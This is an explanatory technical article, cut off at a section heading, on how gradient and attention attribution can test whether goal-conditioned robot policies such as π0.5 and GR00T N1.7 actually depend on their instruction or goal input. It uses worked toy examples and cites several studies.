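# Gradient and attention attribution as a test of whether an agent's actions depend on its goal input

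## Goal inputs and why success does not show that they are used

Many trained agents receive their goal as an explicit part of their input. A robot arm gets a written instruction along with its camera images, and an agent in a simulated maze gets the coordinates of its target square. But a network can make little use of an input it receives, so the goal may not influence the agent's actions. Attribution methods offer one way to check. They score how much each part of an input mattered to a network's output, using either gradients (how fast the output changes as the input changes) or attention weights (how strongly one position in a transformer reads from another). Most recent work on this question concerns robots that take instructions in ordinary language.

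A policy is the function, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to its next action. A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as a second input. It is written π(a | s, g), the probability of action a when the agent observes s and has goal g. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also calls this a "universal policy" and pairs it with a reward of 1 if the agent reaches the goal state and 0 otherwise. The goal channel is the part of the input that carries g.

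### What a goal channel can carry

The simplest goal input is a vector of numbers, such as an object's target position. With such a goal, the reward in *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (2020) can be the negative distance between the current state and the target.

A goal can also be a picture of the desired outcome. Learning from raw pixels is hard, so *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) compresses both the current view and the goal picture into a short learned code. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) requires such a code to hold enough information for an optimal policy and to drop whatever is irrelevant to reaching the goal. An attribution score of zero on a background pixel of the goal image may therefore mean that the encoder dropped irrelevant detail, as it should, even though the agent does use its goal.

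*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats goals as constraints on future states. On that view, an image goal specifies a single target state, while a sentence can leave most of the state open. Finally, some policies take a number for how well the episode should go, often a desired return, which is the total reward the agent should collect.

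One policy can have several of these channels at once. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a robot model from Physical Intelligence whose prompt can contain a task ("peel vegetables"), the current subtask ("pick up the peeler"), images of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and labels for speed, mistakes and quality on a scale from 1 to 5. The labels work much like a desired return. During training they drop parts of the prompt at random, so the model can also run with only some of them. The question of whether such a model uses "its goal" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the channel.

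### How an instruction reaches a robot's action

π0.7 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy built on a vision-language model that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor actions. Two other VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, are the usual subjects of attribution studies. Each has a pretrained backbone that reads images and text as tokens (small units, each represented by a vector) and a separate module that produces actions. Tokens exchange information through attention: each position assigns weights between 0 and 1 to the positions it can read, and takes in a weighted mix of their contents.

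The action module of π0.5 is called the "action expert", a design that goes back to *π0* (2024). *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes the expert as a transformer with 300 million parameters that runs alongside a backbone of about 2 billion. Both have 18 layers. At every layer, the action tokens attend to one another and to the backbone's image, text and robot-state tokens in one shared attention operation. No information passes from the expert to the backbone. Because the image and text tokens also attend to each other, an instruction can affect the action directly through the text tokens or indirectly through the image tokens. Researchers can mask one of these pathways to see what the robot does without it.

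There is a wrinkle in how π0.5 runs. Given "put away the dishes", it can first write itself a subtask such as "pick up the plate" and then act on that:

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) · π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ)

Here o is the observation, ℓ is the user's prompt and ℓ̂ is the subtask. In this mode the prompt affects the action only through ℓ̂, so a test on the action expert checks whether the action depends on the subtask text.

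GR00T N1.7 separates the two modules more. It has 3 billion parameters, with a 2-billion-parameter backbone and a 32-layer action module (NVIDIA, 2026). The basic design comes from NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025). The backbone processes the images and the instruction, and the action tokens read from the backbone's tokens in the action module's cross-attention layers. These alternate with self-attention layers, in which the action and robot-state tokens read only from each other. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) adds that by default the action module can read the language tokens only at every fourth layer, or eight of the 32, which matters for measuring language use.

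Both models output an action chunk, a block of consecutive future actions (50 in π0.5 and 16 in the original GR00T N1). They generate it by flow matching. Training mixes a demonstrated chunk x₁ with random noise x₀ to get x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, and the network learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ from the mixture, the time t and the observation. For a single-number action with noise −0.6 and demonstrated action 0.4, the halfway mixture is −0.1 and the velocity is 1.0, so moving at that velocity for the remaining half of the time gives 0.4. At run time the model starts from pure noise and follows its own predicted velocities, in ten steps for π0.5 and four for GR00T N1. So the output to explain is a block of numbers produced by several network passes, and it varies with the noise draw even when the goal stays the same.

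### Succeeding without the goal

Most VLAs learn by imitation. The most direct version, which *Bridging Language and Action* (2023) calls goal-conditioned behavioral cloning, gives the network a state and a goal from a demonstration and penalizes the difference between its action and the expert's. This loss covers only the pairings of state and goal that occur in the data. Relabeling, a common technique, adds goals by treating later states in a trajectory as if they had been the goal. But every new goal at a given state is paired with the same action, so the network can still fit a single trajectory without using the goal.

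In a toy example, an arm follows the policy a = w_s·s + w_g·g, where s is the kitchen and g is the requested cup. It reaches left when a is positive and right when a is negative. The demonstrators always received a request for the left cup (g = +1) in kitchen A (s = +1) and for the right cup (g = −1) in kitchen B (s = −1). Any two weights that add up to 1 reproduce every demonstration perfectly, so any score on the training pairings is the same for all such policies. Their actions can differ when the right cup is requested in kitchen A (s = +1, g = −1). Weights (w_s, w_g) of (0, 1) give a = −1, which is correct. Weights of (1, 0) give +1 and weights of (0.7, 0.3) give +0.4, so both policies reach for the wrong cup.

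Real robot data often look like the two kitchens, because operators tend to repeat one task in one fixed scene. To test how well a policy can perform from the scene alone, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a 4-billion-parameter VLA with the instruction masked out. They compared it with the same architecture trained normally, on RoboCasa (24 simulated tabletop tasks) and on the four suites of LIBERO, another simulated benchmark.

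| Mean success rate | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO-Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

The instruction adds about three percentage points to the success rate on RoboCasa and nothing on LIBERO-Object. LIBERO-Goal is the exception because it uses the same scene for several tasks, so the same bowl might have to go in the drawer or on the stove. The suite has ten tasks, so 9.8% is roughly the success rate a policy would get by picking one at random and carrying it out well.

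Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with an inequality from information theory, I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v). The left side is how much the action a can reveal about the instruction ℓ once the scene v is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction still is given the scene. With two equally likely tasks per scene, the upper bound is one bit, and with one task per scene it is zero. Their conclusion that such data prevent a model from learning to depend on language seems too strong, since the toy policy with weights (0, 1) fits the two-kitchen data perfectly and depends only on the goal. The problem is still serious, because the data do not reward dependence on the goal.

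The table compares two separately trained models, so it shows that language was unnecessary for success, but not whether the model given instructions used them. One of Lian and colleagues' results suggests that it sometimes does. On SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark that looks different from the training data, the model without instructions scored close to 0%, while the model with instructions averaged 55.2%. If the second model had learned to rely on vision alone, it should have failed there too.

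Even in varied scenes, the robot's state can reveal the task once it starts to move. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, give the example of an arm halfway to the soup, whose position and motion can already reveal the task. Their proof starts with any policy and, in states that reveal the task, replaces the instruction it receives with the one the state implies. The two instructions are always identical in the demonstrations, so the altered policy has exactly the same training loss, even though it can't respond to the user in those states. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind doesn't change this.

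Success is evidence that a policy uses its goal input when a policy that ignored the goal would fail. Black and colleagues tested π0.5 this way. They placed five objects on a counter and commanded the policy to move one that was farther away than the rest. They estimated that a policy that could not interpret the command would choose correctly about 20% of the time. Ai and colleagues went further by asking policies to do the opposite of what the training data showed, putting trash in the dish bin and dishes in the trash. π0.7 did much better on this than its predecessors, so training on biased data does not necessarily make a policy ignore instructions.

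### Sensitivity, contribution and correct selection

"The agent uses its goal" can mean at least three things. The first is that the action is sensitive to the goal, so changing the goal input g changes the action a. The second is that the goal contributes to this particular action, so some share of a is due to this g and not to the scene. The third is that the goal selects the correct behavior, so an agent asked for the right-hand cup reaches for that cup.

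The toy policy with weights (0.7, 0.3) satisfies the first two meanings but not the last. In kitchen A, changing the request from left to right moves the action from 1.0 to 0.4, so the policy is sensitive to its goal. The usual request contributes 0.3 of the action's 1.0, measured against a neutral reference goal of g = 0. However, the arm still goes to the wrong cup when the request changes to right.

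Sensitivity and contribution can also differ. Under the policy a = min(1, 2g), with the goal g between 0 and 1, the action is at its maximum when g = 1. A small change in the goal then has no effect, so a measure of local sensitivity returns zero. But without the goal the action would be 0, so a measure of contribution attributes the whole action to the goal.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found the pattern from the toy example in real systems. They tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO-Object, the suite on which Lian and colleagues' model did perfectly well without instructions. With the normal instructions, π0.5 succeeded in 98.2% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 98.5%. Then they kept each scene fixed and named a different object that was visible and within reach. π0.5 went for the original object in 86.5% of trials and for the newly named one in 13.0%. For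 GR00T N1.7, the figures were 96.5% and 1.3%. On physical robots in six scenes, π0.5 went for the original object 80.8% of the time and GR00T N1.7 94.2%.

Jiang and colleagues show that the instruction does have an effect. Replacing the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence cut π0.5's success on the same suite to 64.9%. Changing the instruction also shifted the action predictions read out from the middle layers, and a linear classifier could recover the newly named object from the network's internal activations almost perfectly. The shifts were generally largest for the unrelated sentences, which named no task in the scene, so a large response to a change in the goal input is poor evidence that the policy has understood the goal.

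Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge a similar limit to their own results. They corrupt the instruction but always compare the predicted action with the original demonstration, so their experiments can establish whether and where language influences the action, but not whether the model interpreted the language correctly.

### Two kinds of evidence

In an intervention, researchers change either the goal or an activation inside the network and observe what the agent then does. When they change the goal and hold the observation fixed, the resulting change in the action is the goal-swap effect. Attribution leaves the computation unchanged and uses a chosen rule to divide responsibility for the resulting action among the inputs or internal parts.

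Showing that a goal selects the right behavior requires an intervention, in which someone gives the agent another goal and watches what it does. This takes a lot of work because the agent has to run in closed loop, where each action changes what it sees next. Lian and colleagues' test on RoboCasa takes 50 trials on each of 24 tasks, or 1,200 episodes per model, and trials on a physical robot need someone to reset the scene. Attribution takes less work because it uses recorded data. Wulff and Cangelosi sampled 10,000 time steps from existing demonstrations and analyzed them on a single GPU, without a robot or simulator.

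Gradient attribution saves little compute when the question is only whether the action depends on the instruction, because swapping the instruction on a recorded frame and recomputing the action also takes little compute and needs no gradients. It saves much more when the question is where in the network that dependence lies, because testing internal locations by intervention requires rerunning the network for each one. π0.5's action expert has 18 layers and 50 action tokens, so patching each token at each layer takes 900 extra passes for a single denoising step. A gradient-based estimate covers all 900 locations with two forward passes and one backward pass. One backward pass also gives a score for every word in the instruction.

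The gradient estimate can be wrong, so Wulff and Cangelosi use gradients to find the layers that seem to matter, then intervene on some of them to check.

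## Choosing the action score, the goals and the states to test

Gradient attribution uses the gradient of a single number, so researchers must first reduce a policy's output to one number. On LIBERO, each action has seven coordinates: three for moving the gripper, three for turning it, and one for opening or closing it. Jiang and colleagues compare ten such actions at a time for π0.5, or 70 numbers. Researchers must also choose where in the network to read the goal, which other goal to compare it with, and which moments of an episode to test.

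### The number to explain

Some agents pick from a short list of actions, such as the buttons of a game. The network computes a raw score for each action, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The chosen action's logit is a poor score to use for attribution, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Suppose the only actions, "left" and "right", have logits of 2 and 1 under one goal, and 5 and 4 under another. The logit for "left" rises by 3, but its probability stays at 73%.

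The log-probability of the chosen action avoids this problem, but it rises whenever any other action becomes less likely, even a useless one. The difference between two logits, here "left" minus "right", isolates the choice that should depend on the goal. However, researchers have to know in advance which two actions matter, and the difference doesn't show them when a third action may have a higher logit than both.

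Some agents also estimate a value, the total reward they expect from the current state. The value can depend on the goal even when the action doesn't. For example, two rooms behind the same door, one near and one far, have different values but need the same first step. The action can also depend on the goal when the value doesn't, as when an arm must reach for one of two cups at equal distances on either side of it.

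For a robot arm, a single coordinate such as sideways motion is easy to interpret, but it may miss the difference between two goals that differ mainly in height. The gripper coordinate is often uninformative because the gripper closes on either object. Jiang and colleagues average the squared changes over all the coordinates, in the model's own normalized units, which captures every change but discards its direction.

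Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, use a score that keeps the action's direction. They copy internal activations from one task into a run of another, then use cosine similarity to check which task's normal action the result resembles more. Cosine similarity ignores length, so an arm that barely moves can count as a perfect match. The comparison also means little when the two normal actions are alike, so they exclude steps where the two similarities differ by 0.05 or less. These near-ties made up 0.3% of steps for π0.5 but 60.0% for X-VLA, a smaller VLA, so they also report results with the near-ties included.

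Finally, the action score can be a training loss, such as Wulff and Cangelosi's error against the original demonstration. Suppose the demonstrated action is +1 and the correct action under a changed goal is −1. A policy that follows the new goal has a squared error of 4, the same as one that malfunctions and outputs +3. A policy that ignores the change and still outputs +1 has an error of 0, the lowest possible. For future work, Wulff and Cangelosi suggest using targets that fit the changed instruction.

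### Sharing the noise between goals

The random noise in a flow-matching policy can hide the effect of a goal. Suppose a new instruction shifts one action coordinate by 0.2, and the noise gives that coordinate a standard deviation of 0.5. If the runs with the old and new instructions use independent noise, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.71, more than three times the effect. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 50 pairs of runs. If the noise simply adds to the action, starting both runs from the same noise cancels it, and one pair gives exactly 0.2.

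In a real policy, noise and goal interact, so one shared draw isn't enough. The policy might reach left from some draws and right from others, and a new goal might change the proportions without affecting the one draw that the researchers happened to test. Averaging over several shared draws deals with this. The goal-swap effect is then

Δ = mean over z of [a(s, g′, z) − a(s, g, z)]

where g is the original goal, g′ the new one and z the noise. Li and colleagues use four shared draws per instruction. In their closed-loop trials they also fix the noise for each query to the policy, so two runs coincide until the instruction changes.

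Jiang and colleagues also start denoising from the same noise for every instruction, and hold the camera images, robot state and history fixed. But the partly denoised actions differ after the first step, so their comparison of a given layer at a later step includes differences that built up earlier as well as that layer's own response to the instruction. For a policy that outputs probabilities over a list of actions, researchers can compare the probabilities directly and avoid sampling.

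### Whether the change points the right way

To check the direction of a goal-swap effect, researchers need the required change d*, the difference between the action that the new goal calls for and the action under the old one. Li and colleagues estimate d* by taking the average motion in successful runs of the new task from similar states and subtracting the policy's average motion under the old instruction. They then define the transmission ratio:

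ρ = (Δ · d*) / |d*|²

This is the fraction of the required change that the policy actually makes in the required direction.

Suppose the first coordinate is sideways motion, with left negative, and the second is height. The new goal requires a change of (−1, 1), one unit left and one unit up. The observed change is (0, 0.5). The dot product is 0 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and |d*|² is 1 + 1 = 2, so ρ = 0.25. Other observed changes give quite different results:

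| Observed change Δ | Length of Δ | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| (−1, 1), exactly as required | 1.41 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | −1 |
| (0, 2) | 2.00 | 1 |

The change (2, 2) is twice as long as the required one and makes no progress toward the new goal, yet a score based on squared change would rank it first. The change (1, −1) is the right size but points the opposite way. The last row shows that ρ can be a perfect 1 even when the arm goes up twice as far as it should and never goes left. It therefore helps to report what remains after subtracting ρd* from Δ, which here is (1, 1).

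Li and colleagues report a case in which a sizable change in the actions doesn't redirect the robot. They ran π0.5 on the same recorded observations with two instructions, one for a bowl on a stove and one for an identical bowl on a cabinet. At the start of the episode, the average action chunks differed by 2.72 in the model's action units and headed for different bowls. Thirty steps later they still differed by 0.81, but all 16 sampled chunks under either instruction headed for the stove.

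The ratio is undefined when d* is zero and unstable when two goals need nearly the same action. Estimating d* also requires successful examples of the new task from nearby states, and there may be none.

Where d* is available, it can also be used to define a good action score, y = (a · d*) / |d*|². In the example, y is (height − sideways motion) / 2. Swapping the goal changes the average y by exactly ρ, so an attribution of y covers progress toward the new goal and excludes irrelevant motion.

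Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, offer a rougher check that doesn't need d*. They compute the action with and without the instruction and exaggerate the difference:

a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without)

Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary action, and larger values amplify the effect of the instruction. On tasks that required something other than the familiar behavior, amplification raised the share of trials in which π0.5 touched the named object from 30.8% to 40.5%. This suggests the instruction was shifting the action partly in the right direction, but too weakly.

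### Where to read the goal

An instruction enters the network as token numbers. Researchers can swap these numbers, but a gradient with respect to them is meaningless because they are only positions in a vocabulary list. A gradient is first usable at the embedding, the vector that the network looks up for each token. The instruction affects the action only through these embeddings, so a score computed there also counts influence that later passes through the image tokens.

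In later layers, a token's position doesn't reliably indicate where its information came from. Jiang and colleagues' linear classifiers could identify both the scene and the named object from the activations at the instruction tokens alone. A score for those positions at a late layer may therefore partly measure the scene, and it misses any goal information that has moved to the image positions.

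Wulff and Cangelosi measure further downstream, inside the action module, just after the attention output in each layer. This is a sensible place to find which layers take in language, but measurements there don't show which word of the instruction mattered.

A policy that writes text before acting has a second place to read the goal. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) examines a policy that generates a chain of reasoning first, and replaces object names in three ways:

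- In the first condition, only the reasoning contains the wrong names.
- In the second, the instruction contains them and the policy writes its reasoning from that.
- In the third, the instruction is equally wrong, but the policy receives the reasoning it would have written for the correct one.

The gap between the last two conditions measures how much of the instruction's effect goes through the reasoning. If researchers keep the written reasoning fixed when they attribute the action to the instruction tokens, they miss that part of the effect. The same problem arises when π0.5 generates its own subtask.

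### Which goals to compare

The new goal should be one the robot could pursue in the same scene, since otherwise there is no required change to compare with. Wulff and Cangelosi alter instructions in five ways: synonyms, more general words, reversed directions, objects that aren't there, and an empty string. Of these, only reversed directions, such as "the right plate" for "the left plate", regularly give the robot a different and possibly feasible task. Using the empty string amounts to choosing a reference goal, which has its own problems.

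Jiang and colleagues' test set for studying internal activations suits this purpose better because the scene does not predict the goal. It pairs each of ten LIBERO-Object scenes with six possible targets, all present in the scene, and keeps the robot's starting state fixed. This gives 60 scene-target combinations in total and 30 ordered target swaps per scene.

Even a feasible swap changes the wording as well as the goal. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) studies pairs of instructions that have the same goal and differ by a single edit, yet lead to significantly different success rates. Dong, Han and colleagues made a more extreme change in *When Does Language Matter?* (2026), translating the LIBERO instructions into nine languages. π0.5's average success fell from 96.9% in English to between 55.4% and 61.2%, and on LIBERO-Goal to between 11.4% and 16.8%. Bad translations are an unlikely cause,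 because translating the instructions back into English gave predictions that were 98–99% consistent with the originals.

A goal swap therefore needs a paraphrase as a control. If replacing "pick up the ketchup" with "pick up the milk" changes the action no more than replacing it with "grab the ketchup", the policy may be responding only to the wording.

### Which moments to test

Removing the instruction from a trained policy shows which tasks it can complete from the scene alone. In Fang and colleagues' tests without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-parameter VLA, succeeded in 98.2% of trials on LIBERO-Object but only 10.0% on LIBERO-Goal. π0.5 succeeded in 56.6% and 10.2%. Grant and colleagues also found low success for π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal (6.0%), but only 22.0% on LIBERO-Object. They ran 50 episodes per suite, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two LIBERO-Object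 results for π0.5. The two groups may have used different checkpoints or removed the prompt differently. Running this test on the exact policy under study is safer than assuming that a benchmark has the same effect on every model.

Small changes to the scene also affect the results. Fang and colleagues asked three VLAs for unfamiliar targets, then repeated the test without the object used in each scene's training task. The average rate of touching the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. Researchers who test only scenes without the familiar object will overestimate how well a policy follows its goal.

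The timing of the test state within an episode also matters, because a policy may stop responding to its goal early on. Li and colleagues changed the instruction partway through the two-bowl task. π0 and π0.5 followed the new instruction in 80 of 80 trials when the change came at the start, but in only 2 of 80 when it came 15 steps later. The gripper typically closed on the bowl only after 37 to 51 steps, so the policies had mostly stopped responding to a changed instruction long before they grasped a bowl.

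An agent can stop responding to changes in one part of its goal earlier than in another. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 followed only 12 of 48 changes of object made at step 20, but it followed every change of destination made up to step 40. Researchers testing at step 30 could therefore find strong or weak goal use, depending on which word they changed.

Li and colleagues also have a way to sort states before measuring anything. They trained a classifier to guess the task from the policy's image features, computed with an empty instruction. In the two-bowl task the scenes are identical at the start, so the classifier can't tell the tasks apart. By step 10 it identified the task correctly 96% of the time with π0's features and 100% with π0.5's. States where such a classifier does no better than chance are the ones where a policy can't succeed reliably without its instruction.

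Dong and colleagues' results also point to the early part of a task. Translation changed π0.5's internal activations mainly at a few steps, and the action's gradient with respect to the words, relative to the image, tended to be high at the same steps. Of the 100 failures they sampled, 53 first went wrong while the robot was moving to its target and 18 during the grasp.

An average over random steps can therefore understate goal use at the steps where the goal is still open. Wulff and Cangelosi sampled their 10,000 steps from 378 demonstrations with about 101,000 steps in total, or roughly 267 per demonstration. If the goal were open only for the first ten steps, as in the two-bowl task, about 4% of the sample would come from those steps. The true share is probably higher, because their tasks have several stages and the choice of object can reopen midway.

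## Gradients of the action with respect to the goal

The gradient of an action score y with respect to the goal measures how fast y changes as the goal changes. If the goal consists of numbers g₁, g₂ and so on, the gradient is the list of partial derivatives ∂y/∂gᵢ at a fixed observation. One backward pass through the network computes these derivatives and those for every other input, including pixels. A saliency map displays the sizes of the derivatives over the input.

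For a small change δ in the goal, the gradient predicts the new score:

y(g + δ) ≈ y(g) + Σ (∂y/∂gᵢ) · δᵢ

The toy policy a = 0.7s + 0.3g has a goal gradient of 0.3 everywhere. Because the policy is linear, multiplying this gradient by the change in goal gives the exact change in action, even for a large change. Swapping the goal from +1 to −1 changes the action by 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6. Real networks aren't linear, and swapping goals usually changes the goal input by a large amount, so the same calculation can be inaccurate for them.

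### Multiplying by the input

A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input. Researchers often multiply each derivative by the value of its input, giving gᵢ · ∂y/∂gᵢ, to estimate how much that input contributes. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) justify this in *SmoothGrad* with the linear case, where an input's weight times its value is exactly what it adds to the output. In kitchen A, the scene adds 0.7 × 1 and the goal adds 0.3 × 1, which sum to the action of 1.0.

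Multiplying also removes the effect of units. If a policy receives its target in centimeters instead of meters, the goal values grow by a factor of 100 and the gradient shrinks by the same factor, so their product stays the same.

The drawback of gradient times input is that an input of zero always gets a score of zero. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly recognizes a black ball on a white background. If zero encodes black, the map can never highlight the ball. Similarly, if the goal is a target at (0, 5), its first coordinate gets no attribution, even if moving the target sideways would make the arm turn. The method implicitly uses zero as the reference goal, which is reasonable for some goal vectors but odd for word embeddings, since a vector of zeros doesn't represent a word.

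### Averaging over noise

Smilkov and colleagues found that gradients can fluctuate sharply between inputs that look identical. They moved an image classifier's input along a very short line, with no visible change in the picture and no change in the predicted class, and the derivatives for a single pixel still varied a lot. Their remedy is to add random noise to the input many times and average the resulting gradients:

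smoothed gradient = (1/n) Σ ∇y(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends a noise level (σ) of 10–20% of the input's range and reports little improvement beyond 50 samples. The maps were judged by eye because there was no ground truth to compare them with.

*AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise remaining in the maps to noisy images with pixel values outside the valid range. This problem is probably worse for written instructions, because a word embedding with random noise added almost never matches any word.

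### Computing the gradient for a policy

The whole procedure for one moment in an episode is as follows:

1. Run the policy on a recorded observation and goal, with a fixed noise draw if it generates actions by flow matching.
2. Reduce the output to one action score.
3. Run a backward pass to get the score's gradient at the goal input (the embeddings, for a written instruction) and at the other inputs.
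4. Repeat for several noise draws and average the gradients, keeping their signs.
5. Multiply by the input values if the question is about contribution.
6. Pool the scores within each input channel into one number, and divide by the total to get the goal's share.

In a flow-matching policy, the backward pass must go through every denoising step. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) explains how to do this for InstructVLA, a VLA that also writes text. The method bypasses the points where the inference code cuts off gradients, and makes each denoising step create new values instead of overwriting old ones that the backward pass may still need. It then computes the gradient of a randomly weighted sum of the action's coordinates, which takes one backward pass instead of one per coordinate. A random weighting can reveal whether the action is sensitive to an input at all, but weighting by the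 required change d* is better for testing goal use.

As a check, *Say the Same, Act Differently* also moves the input by 0.01 in both directions along the gradient and measures how much the action actually changes.

*STAR* (2026) uses another score for π0.5. It averages the actions in a chunk into a single vector u and measures the length of u along its current direction, which it holds fixed during the backward pass. The gradient then shows which pixels make the action larger or smaller, but it misses pixels that change only the action's direction. If u is (1, 0) and a new goal adds a small upward motion of (0, 0.1), the score doesn't change. *STAR* uses the score to measure how much of the image gradient falls on the task's object, and it may work well for that, but it is a poor test of goal use because a new goal often requires the arm to move in a different direction.

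### Gradient maps in game-playing agents

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied gradient maps from image classification to agents playing Atari games. Their network has one stream that estimates the value of the current state and another that estimates each action's advantage, or how much better it is than the average action. They computed the absolute gradient of each stream's output with respect to the screen. In the racing game Enduro, the value map highlighted the score display and the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was mostly empty unless a car was directly ahead. These agents had no goal input, but the example illustrates how much a map depends on the output whose gradient it shows.

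The maps were often hard to read. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, suggested that this is because a gradient can point toward images that could never occur in the game. They blurred one small patch of the screen at a time instead and measured the change in the policy's logits:

saliency of a patch = ½ ‖logits(original) − logits(blurred)‖²

They note that this approximates the gradient in one direction, toward the blurred image. Similarly, multiplying the gradient with respect to the goal by the difference between two real goals, ∇y · (g′ − g), estimates the effect of a change that someone might actually make.

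But their formula gives a patch a high score if blurring it raises every logit by the same amount, even though this leaves the probabilities unchanged. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) found in *Explain Your Move* that such methods often highlight regions irrelevant to the action taken. Their alternative measures how a change to the input affects the chosen action's expected reward relative to the other actions.

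In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) compared several kinds of gradient map on the games Breakout and Seaquest. They judged plain gradients very poorly suited to debugging because the maps were so noisy. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, gave the clearest maps and helped them find two programming errors in the value stream of an agent that scored well despite the errors.

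However, Rosynski and colleagues found no visible link between the maps and the chosen action. They expected a map to emphasize a particular fish when the agent swam toward or away from it, but it didn't. The maps seemed to show which objects the network could detect rather than why it acted. Guided backpropagation has also done badly in tests that randomize an image classifier's weights.

Most of this work relied on people looking at a few maps and telling a plausible story, a practice that *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) criticizes. More recent work is more quantitative. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) adds up the scores for each object or input channel and tracks the totals during training. It mainly uses a method that passes relevance backward layer by layer, and repeats the key results with plain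 gradients.

One of the agents Beylier and colleagues studied controls a simulated arm that has to press the right button out of four. It receives camera images and proprioception, such as its joint angles. When the buttons were always in the same place, the agent had little need to look at them, and proprioception received more attribution than vision. Attribution to the buttons rose significantly in agents trained with buttons that moved. This resembles the problem with instructions in fixed scenes, where an input that adds no information during training may end up with little influence.

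### Shares for vision, language and previous action

*MAEA* (Jain, Tamarapalli et al., 2023) used gradients to measure how much policies depend on their instructions, several years before the current VLA studies. It examined four policies trained on ALFRED, a benchmark in which a simulated robot follows written instructions for household tasks: the benchmark's own baseline, MOCA, the Episodic Transformer (ET) and HiTUT. At each step, the policies receive a camera image, the instruction and the previous action. The baseline and MOCA combine these inputs with a recurrent network, while ET and HiTUT use a transformer.

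Jain and colleagues differentiated the probability of the most likely action. They decided against the training loss because its gradient mixes what the policy uses with what it should use to imitate the expert better. They computed gradient times input at the fusion layer, where the three channels come together, and combined the results within each channel using the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares).

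They ran the trained policies on 100 of 820 expert trajectories in scenes seen during training. They avoided the policies' own trajectories because most of the policies fail often and get stuck in irrelevant situations, such as facing a wall. For comparison, they measured randomly initialized copies of each network with five seeds.

| Policy | Attribution before training | Attribution after training |
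| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Mostly previous action | Fairly even, vision highest |
| MOCA | Mostly previous action | Language slightly highest |
| ET | Previous action and vision, very little language | Vision far ahead |
| HiTUT | Even | Fairly even, vision highest |

The column for untrained networks is the most useful part of the experiment. A randomly initialized network hasn't learned to follow instructions, yet each channel still has a share, and in two cases the previous action accounts for most of the total. A language share of 30%, for example, means little without the same network's share before training. Jain and colleagues also observe that the better-performing policies started with more even shares, but this could easily be a coincidence, since there are only four policies and they differ in many other ways.

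The shares at the fusion layer may understate the instruction's influence. MOCA, for example, uses the instruction to generate filters for its image features, so some of what counts as vision at the fusion layer depends on the instruction. Jain and colleagues also never changed the instruction to see whether the action changed.

Using a probability as the score also makes the attributions depend on the policy's confidence. With two actions, the gradient of the chosen action's probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so all the attributions shrink by a factor of about 25 as the policy becomes confident, even if the logits depend on the inputs exactly as before. Jain and colleagues report that HiTUT, the best of the four policies, had low attribution overall, but this may just reflect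 its confidence.

Using the log-probability instead of the probability p divides the gradient by p, which enlarges it, as *RobustVLA* (2025) notes. Within a time step, this scales every input's score by the same factor, so the shares stay the same. But it affects averages over many steps, where steps with larger gradients count for more.

### Language attribution during an episode

ALFRED's instructions describe the steps of a task in order, so a policy that follows them should depend on later words as the episode goes on. Jain and colleagues tested this by computing gradient times input for each word's embedding, taking the largest absolute value as the word's score αᵢ, and finding the average position of the attribution in an instruction of n words:

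c = Σ i·|αᵢ| / (n · Σ |αᵢ|)

In a ten-word instruction, c is 0.3 if all the attribution is on the third word and 0.9 if it is all on the ninth. For MOCA, c rose steadily as the episode progressed. There was no such trend for the baseline or ET, and language's share of the attribution was also lower for both than for MOCA. Jain and colleagues left out HiTUT because it doesn't read earlier instructions when choosing its next action.

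MOCA's result is better evidence of goal use than its language share, because it is harder to explain by the size of the language embedding or other fixed features of the architecture. The measure is still crude, since c is 0.55 both when attribution is split equally between the first and last of ten words and when it is spread evenly over all ten.

The shares of the three channels changed much less. They stayed roughly the same throughout, although Jain and colleagues had expected policies to depend more on vision and the previous action while exploring, and more on language later. The shares were also similar for moving around and for handling objects.

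### How pooling decides the share

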